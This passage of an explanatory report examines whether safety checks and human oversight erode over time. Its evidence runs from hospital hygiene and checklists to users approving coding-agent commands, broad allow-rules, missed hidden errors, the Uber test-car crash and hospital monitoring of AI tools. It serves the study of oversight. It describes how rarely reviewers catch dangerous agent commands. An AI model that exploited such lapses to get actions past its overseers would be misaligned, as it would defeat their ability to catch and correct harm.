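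Kenny and colleagues recommend models that let the effect vary with exposure time. The most flexible of these estimates a separate effect for each month of exposure. Researchers can then report both the average effect over the whole period, which is (20 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 10 points in this example, and the long-term effect, which is 5 points. The long-term figure is much less certain because only Team A reached its third month with the reminder. Trials of this kind typically stop collecting data once every group has started. One more month of data would show how Team B did in its third month.

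These models also assume that a measure works equally well in every calendar month. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) deals with effects that depend on the calendar as well.

### Badge monitoring in 42 hospitals

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) uses data from the staggered rollout of a hand hygiene monitoring system. More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers, in 71 units at 42 hospitals, wore radio badges that recorded each time they used a hand sanitiser dispenser. Proventix, the company behind the system, supplied up to three and a half years of data, covering about 20 million occasions for hand cleaning.

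The units switched the badges on at different times over three years. According to a 2015 conference abstract with the same title (Staats, Dai and colleagues), this let the researchers separate the effect of the badges from general trends and public campaigns.

Hand cleaning rose sharply at first. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that staff used the dispensers 28.4 times per bed per day in the 17 days before the badges went live and 46 times at launch, a rise of 62%. Workers without badges did not change their behaviour. Use kept rising until month 20, then slowly declined. Three years after launch it was back to its first-month level, still far above its level before the badges went live.

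The researchers calculated that use would take ten years to fall back to its level before the badges. This assumes that a trend observed for about 16 months would continue for a decade, so the projection is a rough guide at best.

If the study had stopped after a year, it would have shown a gain that was still growing. At the Chicago hospital, by contrast, the surge in hand cleaning at the start of the pandemic was gone about four months later. Gains from monitoring may last much longer than gains from fear, but a single hospital in a pandemic is weak evidence for this.

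The third-year figures also come from fewer units, because only units that started using the badges early could reach a third year before the study ended. If these units differed from the rest, part of the apparent downturn could come from the change in the mix of units.

Results also varied widely between units. Those with higher adherence before the badges gained more from them, which the conference abstract attributes to stronger social norms. A hospital that buys monitoring to improve its worst unit may therefore see less improvement than it hoped for.

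Nine units later stopped tracking individuals, but their dispensers kept recording use. Hand cleaning fell below its level before the programme, whereas a habit built by the badges should have kept it at or above that level. UCLA Anderson Review reports that these units averaged 35 dispenser uses a day before the programme and 28.4 after it ended, a drop of 19%. The article also gives 28.4 as the starting level for the whole programme, so one of the two uses of 28.4 may be an error. The direction of the change is not in doubt, because both of the researchers' abstracts report it.

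Staats and colleagues had predicted that this might happen, based on earlier research on "crowding out". Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, explains the idea in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Before the badges, caregivers cleaned their hands partly because they thought it was right. Monitoring may have replaced that motive with external ones, such as fear of punishment. When monitoring stopped, the external motives disappeared and the original one did not return. Dai said the team lacked the data to examine the psychology, so this explanation is untested.

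Other explanations fit the same numbers. Staff may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared about hand hygiene, and managers may in fact have stopped caring. The nine units were not chosen at random, and a hospital that drops its monitoring may also be cutting back on training, supplies and supervision. In that case, the fall would come mostly from a general loss of organisational attention rather than from removing the badges. Telling these explanations apart would require switching off the badges in randomly chosen units while keeping everything else the same.

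The same research team had earlier found a decline within single shifts. Across 35 hospitals and more than 4,000 caregivers, adherence fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% at the end. An auditor who visited only at the start of shifts would have missed the decline.

### Two hospitals and one checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items and takes about three minutes. The surgical team goes through one part before anaesthesia, one before the first cut and one before the patient leaves the operating room. Two hospitals tracked its use over time and found opposite results.

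In *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital*, Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues (2026) checked 40 randomly chosen patient files a month for 19 months to see whether they contained the paper checklist. During the first 15 months, the hospital trained staff, put up posters and had researchers follow up, and 42.5% of files contained a checklist. In the next four months, 29.4% did.

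The four later months contributed 160 files, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But it began earlier, after use peaked at 60% eight months in, when the project still had seven months to run. The exact peak is uncertain because a sample of 40 files has a margin of error of about 15 points.

A few months with a higher share of emergencies could also lower the overall rate, even if nobody's behaviour had changed, because teams used the checklist in 48.1% of planned operations but only 10.1% of emergencies. At those rates, however, emergencies would have had to rise from about 15% of the sampled operations to almost half to explain the whole fall. Aouicha and colleagues do not claim that the end of the project caused the fall.

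In interviews, nurses gave reasons that would apply at any time, such as staff shortages and surgeons in a hurry. Some also mentioned the lack of follow-up, and one manager told the researchers, "Nobody checks if we do it or not."

Hospital Moinhos de Vento in Porto Alegre, Brazil, performs about 2,000 operations a month. *Quality improvement strategy to enhance compliance* (Röhsig, Maestri and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme there in which the chief surgeon discussed surgical checklist results with each specialty every month. Nurses gained the authority to start the checklist themselves and to report colleagues who obstructed it. A member of the risk management team observed operations daily for 26 months. Checklist use averaged 89% over that period and did not decline.

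The gain was modest because observers had already found the checklist in use in 87% and 79% of operations in the two months before the programme. Part of the gain may also be due to the Hawthorne effect, since the observer came every day. The record therefore shows that checklist use can last for two years under daily observation, but not what would have happened after the observer left, which is the situation the Tunisian figures describe.

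The two hospitals also measured different things. One checked for completed forms, which may have been filled in after the operation, while the other had observers watch whether the team stopped and talked. The Brazilian hospital had also used the checklist for some time before its programme began, whereas in Tunisia its use had depended on individual nurses. These differences could explain much of the contrast even without the difference in follow-up.

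### When records look better than practice

Moinhos de Vento hospital required a nurse to complete an electronic checklist form for every operation, and completion had reached 100%. But staff came to suspect that teams were skipping parts of the checklist or ignoring it, so the hospital started observing operations. The first two months of observation, in 2015, confirmed the suspicion. The hospital estimated that about 400 operations a month were going ahead without the checklist, even though the form had been completed.

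The observers' original measure overstated how well teams followed the checklist. For the first year they recorded whether a team used it, and the results were good. In August 2016 they began to record whether everyone stopped work for the "time out", the pause before the first cut and the most critical part of the checklist. Only 26% of teams did so (the paper also gives the figure as 21%). After the hospital repeated its training, the monthly rate ranged from 60% to 90%. Röhsig and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one measurement from before the retraining, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

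The figures did not decline at any point in that first year. Teams may have skipped the pause from the beginning, in which case nothing had eroded, or they may have gradually stopped doing it. A hospital can't tell which happened if it starts measuring a step late.

*Mixed methods study evaluating the implementation of the WHO hand hygiene strategy* (Müller, Diallo et al., 2021) followed a regional hospital in Guinea that trained its staff and began making its own alcohol hand rub. Adherence to hand hygiene rose from 23.7% before the programme to 71.5% just after the training, then fell to 45.1% six months later. Staff were more likely to clean their hands after touching a patient than before a sterile task.

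During that last round of measurements, nurses in a group discussion called hand rubbing "a reflex for us". Some worried that colleagues were using too much hand rub, but the hospital was using 26.9 litres a month, 36% of the recommended minimum of 74 litres.

The nurses may have been sincere, since they were cleaning their hands almost twice as often as before the programme and few people count the times they forget. The observers worked openly, so true adherence was probably below 45%. Similarly, ten of the 13 nurses interviewed in Tunisia said they had come to appreciate the checklist after initial doubts, but the form was missing from most files. An organisation can learn from a staff survey whether people approve of a safety practice, but it has to check separately whether they follow it.

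### A programme that lasted

The best-known success is the Keystone project, which began in intensive care units in Michigan in the early 2000s. It aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters, the tubes placed in a large vein to give drugs or fluids. Clinicians had to follow five practices: wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters patients no longer needed.

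*Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed the units for three years. Before the project, the mean rate was 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, where one catheter day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The mean rate fell to 1.3 after 16 to 18 months and 1.1 after 34 to 36 months. Over the second 18 months, the rate fell by an estimated 1% per quarter, with a 95% confidence interval from a 9% fall to a 7% rise.

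The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there, but it is weaker evidence than the mean that the gains held. A typical unit had about 450 catheter days in a quarter. At a rate of 1.1 infections per 1,000 catheter days, such a unit would average about half an infection per quarter and, by chance alone, have none in about 60% of quarters. The median would stay at zero until the underlying rate reached roughly 1.5, so it could not have shown a modest rise in infections.

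Selective dropout could also have biased the results, because units that were slipping might have left. Thirteen of the 103 units left after the first 18 months, when the state hospital association began to charge a fee. Their infection rates until then did not differ significantly from those of the units that stayed. An analysis of only the 43 units that reported throughout gave almost the same result as the full analysis.

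The project had no comparison group, so it could not prove that the five practices caused the fall in infections. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, a study of the later English version, notes that research with control groups suggests the effect was probably real. Infections were falling generally during one randomised trial outside Michigan, but they fell faster in hospitals that used the programme.

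Even so, Keystone does not directly show that adherence lasted. Pronovost and colleagues had no funding to check whether units kept up each part of the programme, though nearly all units said informally that they did. They also did not track the use of newer products, such as antiseptic-coated catheters, which could have kept infections low and hidden a decline in staff practice.

The units also kept getting a lot of attention. At the start, each had to name a senior executive to its team, along with a doctor and a nurse who could spend a fifth of their time on the project. After the first 18 months, the teams were to train new staff in the practices, collect infection figures every month and report them to hospital leaders. A health insurer paid hospitals, first for submitting the data and later for low infection rates. Pronovost and colleagues say they can't tell whether the results would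 have lasted if the units had not seen their own figures.

*An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* describes a smaller programme, in an intensive care unit that had four infections in 2009, before the programme, and none in 2011. The unit then had one infection a year in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and the paper concludes that the reduction was not sustained. But those three infections occurred over 4,758 patient days, a rate of 0.63 per 1,000, which is less than a fifth of the 3.4 per 1,000 before the programme, so most of the reduction lasted. The increase from no infections to one a year is too small to show that staff had become less careful.

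### How often do programmes last?

No trustworthy figure exists for the share of new safety programmes that survive. *The sustainability of new programs and innovations* (Wiltsey Stirman, Kimberly and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 125 studies of what happened to programmes after their introduction. Few of the studies defined "sustained" precisely enough for a systematic assessment.

Whether a safety programme was sustained can depend on the definition. The Guinean hospital's programme, and badge monitoring where it stayed switched on, both lasted if results only had to remain better than before the programme began, but failed if results had to stay at their best level.

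Published studies of long-term results may also overstate how often programmes survive. Researchers are more likely to return to a programme that began well, and a hospital that has quietly dropped a measure has no reason to invite them back.

A programme sometimes continues in name after it has lost its purpose. *Prospective Evaluation of Fidelity, Impact and Sustainability of Participatory Workplace Health Teams* (Kotejoshyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers helped three US nursing homes set up teams of ordinary employees to improve staff health and safety. The researchers attended every fortnightly meeting for two to three years, then came monthly, and finally telephoned once a quarter. They had told everyone at the start that they would withdraw gradually.

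For about the first two years, the teams worked as intended. They got healthier food into the vending machines and improved break rooms, and one planted a garden. By the end of the third year, few nurses and care assistants were still taking part, because short staffing and patient care left them no time. At two of the homes, new managers merged the team into a "staff appreciation committee" and a "fun committee" respectively, neither of which was responsible for employee health.

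These homes still had committees, at least in name. Money had run out even earlier, because the company gave each home $700 in the first year and nothing after that. Kotejoshyer and colleagues link the loss of participation to their own withdrawal, but managers also changed and staff ran short at around the same time. With only three homes, they could not separate these causes. They studied the health of employees, which managers may value differently from the safety of patients.

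### What carries over to AI systems

Companies that use AI could run stepped-wedge trials more cheaply than hospitals. Software is already commonly deployed in stages, so a company would only need to randomise the order in which teams receive a new safety measure. The chatbot company could use its review logs to find out within months whether its reminder was losing its effect.

Slow declines would be harder to detect. Hand cleaning in the badge hospitals did not begin to fall until month 20, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. A new model that reaches every team at once is like the news story in month 3. Researchers can allow for its effect while some teams haven't yet started the measure, but after the last team has started, they no longer have that comparison. If reviewers then checked less, researchers couldn't tell from the adherence figures alone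 whether the new model was making fewer mistakes or the reviewers had lost interest.

The experience of Moinhos de Vento, the Brazilian hospital, applies most directly to deployed AI systems, because a log of "approve" clicks can look as perfect as the hospital's electronic forms did. The hospital discovered the problem by sending someone to watch, and found a larger one only when that person began recording the most important step.

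Keystone is harder to copy because its teams could count the harm they were trying to prevent. Even after the mean rate fell to a seventh of its original level, the 90 units together probably still had dozens of infections a quarter, enough to show whether the rate was rising. A company whose chatbot causes one serious injury every few years has no comparable monthly figure to give its staff. It could count less serious errors instead, but that would be useful only if those errors rise and fall with the serious ones.

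Similar studies of leading AI developers would also have too few organisations to compare. Staats and colleagues had 71 units and Keystone had 103, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI systems. Researchers could compare teams within one of these companies, or the many businesses that buy AI products. They could not randomise the decisions of a company's leaders or average over enough companies to cancel out the peculiarities of each. If attention fades among the leaders of an AI laboratory, researchers will have to find the evidence in that laboratory's history.

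Cleaning one's hands also takes seconds and is the same task every time, while judging an AI system's answer can take minutes and requires thought. Hospital staff do their safety checks in the middle of other work, with patients waiting. In that respect they are more like a programmer who has to check an AI assistant's code before a deadline than a reviewer who reads flagged answers all day.

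## Do the people and organisations that use AI systems check them less over time?

Programmers who use an AI agent to write code give it more freedom as they gain experience, but it is much less clear whether they also miss more of its mistakes. Among organisations, Uber cut the number of people watching its automated test cars five months before one of the cars killed a pedestrian, while US hospitals reported checking their AI tools more in 2024 than in 2023.

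Coding agents are a good place to study whether users check AI systems less over time, because the software can log each decision a user makes. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads a programmer's files, writes code and runs commands on their computer. Until August 2026, its default settings required the user to approve each action. The user was supposed to look at each command, such as one that deletes a folder, and decide whether it should run.

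### Approving one command at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether users were careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, and so would someone who refused 3% at random without reading any.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of the proposals in which the agent set out what it intended to do and asked for agreement. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Plans are also less frequent than permission prompts, which a developer may face dozens or hundreds of times a day. The difference suggests that people think about plans, but it doesn't show how many bad commands they let through.

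Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people refuse a dangerous command when a coding agent asks for approval. The testers worked on code with the agent, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The vendor had changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated classifier that Anthropic was about to use instead of the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

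Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group, but if the later group had even 100 testers, a 12-point gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

This is fairly direct evidence that people check an AI system less carefully with repetition, but it covers a single session. The fall in hand cleaning in hospitals also occurred within 12-hour shifts. The experiment cannot show whether a tester who caught few commands by the end of an afternoon would do better again the next morning, or would start each month catching slightly fewer than the month before.

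The later group may also have included more people who approve without reading, because they get through prompts faster and are more likely to reach the fiftieth. The vendor could have avoided this by randomly choosing where in the session each tester would see the dangerous command, and continuing until they reached it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did this.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful (the Hawthorne effect). Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, which gave it a reason to favour a test on which human reviewers did badly. Independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on the exact figures.

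Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% later. Even if rest breaks or shorter sessions prevented this entire decline in detection, human reviewers would still catch only about one dangerous command in six.

### Permissions that stay on

Real users' settings provide evidence over a longer period. A user can write an "allow-rule", which lets Claude Code run certain kinds of command without asking. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

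Most of these allow-rules were too broad, unlike a narrow rule that lets the agent list the files in a folder. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

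The growth in allow-rules was measured over time in people's own work, but it may overstate how much individual users changed. The active users in June were not all the same people as five weeks earlier, and newcomers may have been more relaxed from the start. Rules also stay in force until someone deletes them. If users added rules at a constant rate and rarely deleted any, the share of users with a rule would keep rising even if nobody became less careful.

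A standing permission is harder to notice than a careless click. If a reviewer at the chatbot company told the filter to stop flagging answers about vitamins, the log would contain no flagged answers on that topic, so none would show up as unread. One such decision can remove thousands of later checks, including checks on a new version of the system.

Allow-rules can also make the remaining checks look stricter. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and its user refuses three requests. The user then writes a rule that automatically allows 80 of the harmless ones. If the user still refuses the same three, the approval rate for the requests they review falls from 97% to 85%. Someone who saw only that rate might conclude that the user had become more suspicious of the agent.

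How much protection users lose by switching off the prompts depends on how many dangerous commands they would have caught. At the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands would run even with the prompts on. With the prompts off, all 100 would run, an increase of about 16%. For someone who has already answered 50 prompts and catches 5%, the increase would be about 5%. The many checks these users have given up may therefore have protected them very little. Programmers who know their own code might catch more than the testers did, and would then lose more protection by switching the prompts off.

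### Do experienced users check less or differently?

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier study of Claude Code, which Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does in response to a message), compared with 5% for newer users.

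Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the agent's work and step in when something goes wrong. A less favourable interpretation is that they watch less, and interrupt the agent more only because they no longer stop it by withholding approval.

Interruptions would rise somewhat either way. A user who approves each step can refuse an action when the prompt appears, so they seldom need to interrupt. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent partway through.

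The published interruption rates don't show whether users stop the agent less often over time, because they leave out refused prompts. Suppose a new user interrupts the agent 5 times in 100 turns and also refuses 10 prompts. Later, the user sees no prompts and interrupts 9 times in 100 turns, so the total number of stops has fallen from 15 to 9. If the new user had refused only 2 prompts, the total would have risen from 7 to 9. The 3% refusal rate from August can't be used to tell which case is right, because it is a share of prompts, and a turn can contain many prompts or none.

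*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when it goes wrong. An interruption is an intervention, but it gives little evidence of how closely the person was monitoring. One programmer might follow every step and stop the agent just before it deletes a file, while another might come back from a coffee break and stop it after it has spent ten minutes on the wrong problem. Both would count as one interruption. People also interrupt to add something they forgot to ask for.

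The experienced users were an unusual group. The sample consisted of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study's text. Reaching 750 sessions by mid-February would have taken them about five sessions a day, every day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been willing to trust it from the start, and more cautious people may have stopped using it. The third-year figures for badge monitoring in hospitals had a similar problem.

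New users also began with settings that many of them might not have chosen. According to the study, part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. Their first sessions are therefore a poor measure of how much checking they thought was necessary.

The models also changed during those months. A heavy user's 700th session probably used a better model than their first, so the effect of experience is mixed up with the effect of calendar time. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

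The 39% fall in interventions may or may not be in proportion to the agent's improvement, because a doubled success rate can mean a large or small fall in failures. If the success rate rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell from 70% of tasks to 40%, a drop of 43%, and staff cut their interventions roughly in line with that. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell from 90% to 80%, a drop of only 11%, and staff cut back much more than the agent's record justified. The comparison is rough, since the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the intervention figure covers all sessions.

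Anthropic also argues that users give its models less independence than the models can handle. As evidence, it cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That is a good reason to try the model on long tasks, but users still need to check the results because, by the same estimate, it fails half the time.

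A better test would be to plant the same dangerous command in the sessions of users with different amounts of experience and compare how often they catch it. If users with 750 sessions caught it as often as newcomers while answering far fewer prompts, Anthropic's interpretation would be right.

### How long a visible mistake keeps people alert

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a laboratory experiment on a closely related question. The paper's interviews with 12 regular users of AI had suggested that people check its output less after repeated success, when they are in a hurry or when little is at stake, and more after an obvious mistake. The researchers then tried to measure this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

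Each participant completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the code contained an error but passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not mean the code was correct.

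In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). When a hidden error came right after a task with a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, so a single success seemed to undo most of the effect of the failure.

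The researchers call this result suggestive, which is fair because only six people had a correct task in between. Their totals also don't quite agree. They report a 40% success rate on hidden errors after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the group of 11, the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant. Overall, participants did about as well on hidden errors after a visible failure as on those before it.

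If the effect does fade this quickly, occasional visible mistakes won't keep users alert. Suppose an agent fails visibly in one task in twenty, and its hidden errors are spread evenly across its tasks. Only about one hidden error in twenty will come straight after a visible failure, and the rest will come after tasks that seemed to go well, when people have less reason to look closely. The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, would make this worse.

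Giving participants feedback on their work may have helped for longer. After the first three tasks, they saw the results for their solutions, including errors they had missed. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden errors before seeing the results and 51.4% afterwards. Part of the gain could come from practice, because all participants did the rounds in the same order and all received the feedback.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one on about the same share of tasks with hidden errors in both rounds (91.7% in the first and 91.4% in the second). Their success rate nearly doubled because they chose more relevant checks and were better at understanding the results. A company that recorded only whether its staff had checked would have missed this improvement, and could miss an equally large decline.

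People also judged their own success poorly. When they missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Time spent on the task was a better indicator of success. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of that difference is probably the time it takes to fix an error after finding it.

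Participants who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably better or worse at dealing with hidden errors than those who rarely did. This doesn't support the idea that frequent users have learned to supervise agents more effectively, or the idea that they have become careless. But with 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work and gradually lose the skills they need to supervise it. If that happened to the advanced programmers, they might fix errors at the intermediate rate even if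 they tried as hard as before.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human responses, so careless approvals could reinforce bad actions in later models. Their paper argues from many other studies, and they did not follow a group of overseers to see whether their skills declined. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* did say that their coding skills were getting rusty. A proper test of whether skills decline would measure how well programmers find errors before and after a year of using agents, and compare them with programmers who worked without agents.

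There is even less evidence on individual clinicians, although hospital software could supply it. When an AI tool drafts a medical note, the hospital can keep both the draft and the version the doctor signs. If doctors made fewer changes after a year, they might have stopped reading the drafts closely, or the drafts might have improved. Researchers could tell which by having someone else check a sample of drafts for errors. The period when UW Health's note-taking tool became less accurate would have been a useful test, since attentive doctors should have made many more corrections then. Similarly, a nurse who dismisses more alerts each month may be ignoring them or may have learned which ones are false.

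### The Uber test car

Organisations can weaken a check even when the people doing it have not changed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A trained operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the pedestrian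 or hit her at a lower speed.

The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed its system not to use emergency braking when it could no longer prevent a crash. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. The operator was therefore the only remaining safeguard in this situation.

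About five months earlier, in September and October 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Previously, one operator watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to one person after fitting a tablet that made recording easier. It told investigators that this had allowed it to run more test cars.

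The tablet gave reason to think that recording events had become less work, but not that one person could safely watch the road alone. The sole operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use it. Cutting the crew from two operators to one therefore counts as erosion. NTSB notes that the second operator could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver to pay attention.

Uber could have made up for this by supervising its operators more closely. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can correct a single output or action as it happens, from systemic oversight, in which people study results over many cases and change how the system or organisation works. Having fewer people watch each trip might be reasonable if the company studied recordings of many trips and acted on what it found.

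Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. Uber said managers made random spot checks, but it kept no count of them and acknowledged that they were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phone use. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

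The true number of violations was probably higher, because so few people were checking for them. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever examined a recording of the operator involved in the Tempe crash. No colleague had reported her, she had no disciplinary record, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The investigators attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had driven the same route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. If one trip in 50,000 ended in a fatal failure, an operator who had made 73 trips would have about a one in 700 chance of having seen one. Operators often encountered pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber trained them for it, so they were familiar with the hazard but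 not with a fatal outcome.

The investigation clearly documents one change over time, the removal of the second operator. Otherwise, it describes conditions shortly before the crash. Because Uber kept no record of how often managers watched the videos, nobody can tell whether reviews had declined or always been rare. The investigators also had no measurements of how closely the operator watched the road in her first weeks, so they could not show that her attention had fallen.

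One crash also can't show how common such changes are. Dekker's warning about departures from procedure applies here, since at least 18 other operators had used their phones without killing anyone. But the link between the departure and the death is stronger than in many accident investigations, because investigators could estimate how much time an attentive driver would have had. It is harder to say whether a second operator would have prevented the crash.

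After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The system also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also created a separate safety department with experienced safety managers. Before the crash, its head of operations had been the safety manager, with no background in safety.

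### Do hospitals keep checking their AI tools?

Surveys of hospitals give a better idea of what is typical. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a brief from ASTP, the US government's health technology office, uses American Hospital Association surveys to show that the share of hospitals using predictive AI in their patient record systems rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient returning to hospital soon after going home.

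Hospitals also reported more checking. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* compares the same two years and counts hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. The last column below gives the government's 2024 figures, as Healthcare Dive reports them.

| Type of check | 2023, all or most models | 2024, same analysis | 2024, government figures |
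|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 82% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 74% |
| Monitoring after launch | – | 58.1% | 79% |

MedTech Dive describes another analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them locally for accuracy, close to the 62.6% in the table.

New users of AI could explain only part of the rise in accuracy checks. Suppose every hospital using AI in 2023 still used it in 2024, and all the new users, about 5% of hospitals, checked accuracy. If the existing users had kept checking at the same rate, the rate among all users would have risen from 62.6% to about 65%. It rose to 70.7%, so most of the increase probably came from hospitals that already used AI. This estimate is rough because it combines two analyses with slightly different definitions of AI, and some hospitals may have stopped using it.

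The increase is evidence against hospitals losing interest in their AI tools, at least over those two years. But a hospital can check a tool's accuracy once, before launch, and never again, so the share that checks accuracy could rise every year while hospitals gradually stopped monitoring older tools. The table covers monitoring after launch only for 2024, so it doesn't show whether that monitoring changed.

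The two figures for monitoring in 2024 also differ by 21 points, possibly because of the survey's wording. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked each hospital what proportion of its predictive AI it had evaluated in each way. An analyst can then count only the hospitals that evaluated most or all of it, or include those that evaluated just some.

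If that is the reason, about a fifth of hospitals that used AI were monitoring only some of their tools after launch. The gap is smaller for bias (17 points) and accuracy (11 points), so incomplete checking would be most common in post-launch monitoring, which has to continue. The survey answers don't show whether hospitals were concentrating on the tools that could do the most harm, which would be sensible, or monitoring new tools and neglecting old ones, which would be erosion.

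The percentages also don't show how often a hospital checks a tool. Weekly reviews and a single review six months after launch could both count as monitoring. The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and the Brazilian hospital's perfect checklist forms showed how far a record can differ from practice. Outside reviewers could test how far to trust the national figures by checking, in even a small sample of hospitals, when each tool was last reviewed and what the hospital did about the results.

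Hospitals' use of AI is also moving beyond the tools these questions cover. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* uses a survey that 2,351 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. Generative AI produces text, such as draft notes and replies to patients, so someone has to read a sample of the output to judge it, not just compare predictions with what happened later. A hospital could therefore monitor all its predictive tools, report full coverage in the survey and still have nobody checking the notes that AI drafts for its doctors.

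The hospital association has repeated its survey each year, so researchers could look for erosion by following the same hospitals and counting how many reported monitoring and later stopped. If the survey also asked when each tool went into use and when someone last checked it, researchers could distinguish changes that come with a tool's age from changes across all hospitals over time.

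## Does it matter whether staff feel the effect of a safety measure?

A programmer who lets an AI agent run a bad command may lose their own files, but a reviewer who skips a flagged answer about medicines will probably never learn what happened to the person who asked. If people keep up the checks that help them and neglect the rest, the checks that protect the public would erode first. Hospital staff tend to clean their hands less often when only the patient benefits, but there is only weak evidence that measures that benefit only other people also decline faster.

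### Who pays and who benefits

The person who carries out a safety measure is often not the person it protects. A measure is directly felt if the person applying it experiences its benefit or its failure. A background safeguard, such as logging or an automated classifier, runs without staff acting each time. These two distinctions give four cases, and people's incentives suggest that each will fare differently over time.

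| | Staff experience the benefit | Only other people benefit |
|---|---|---|
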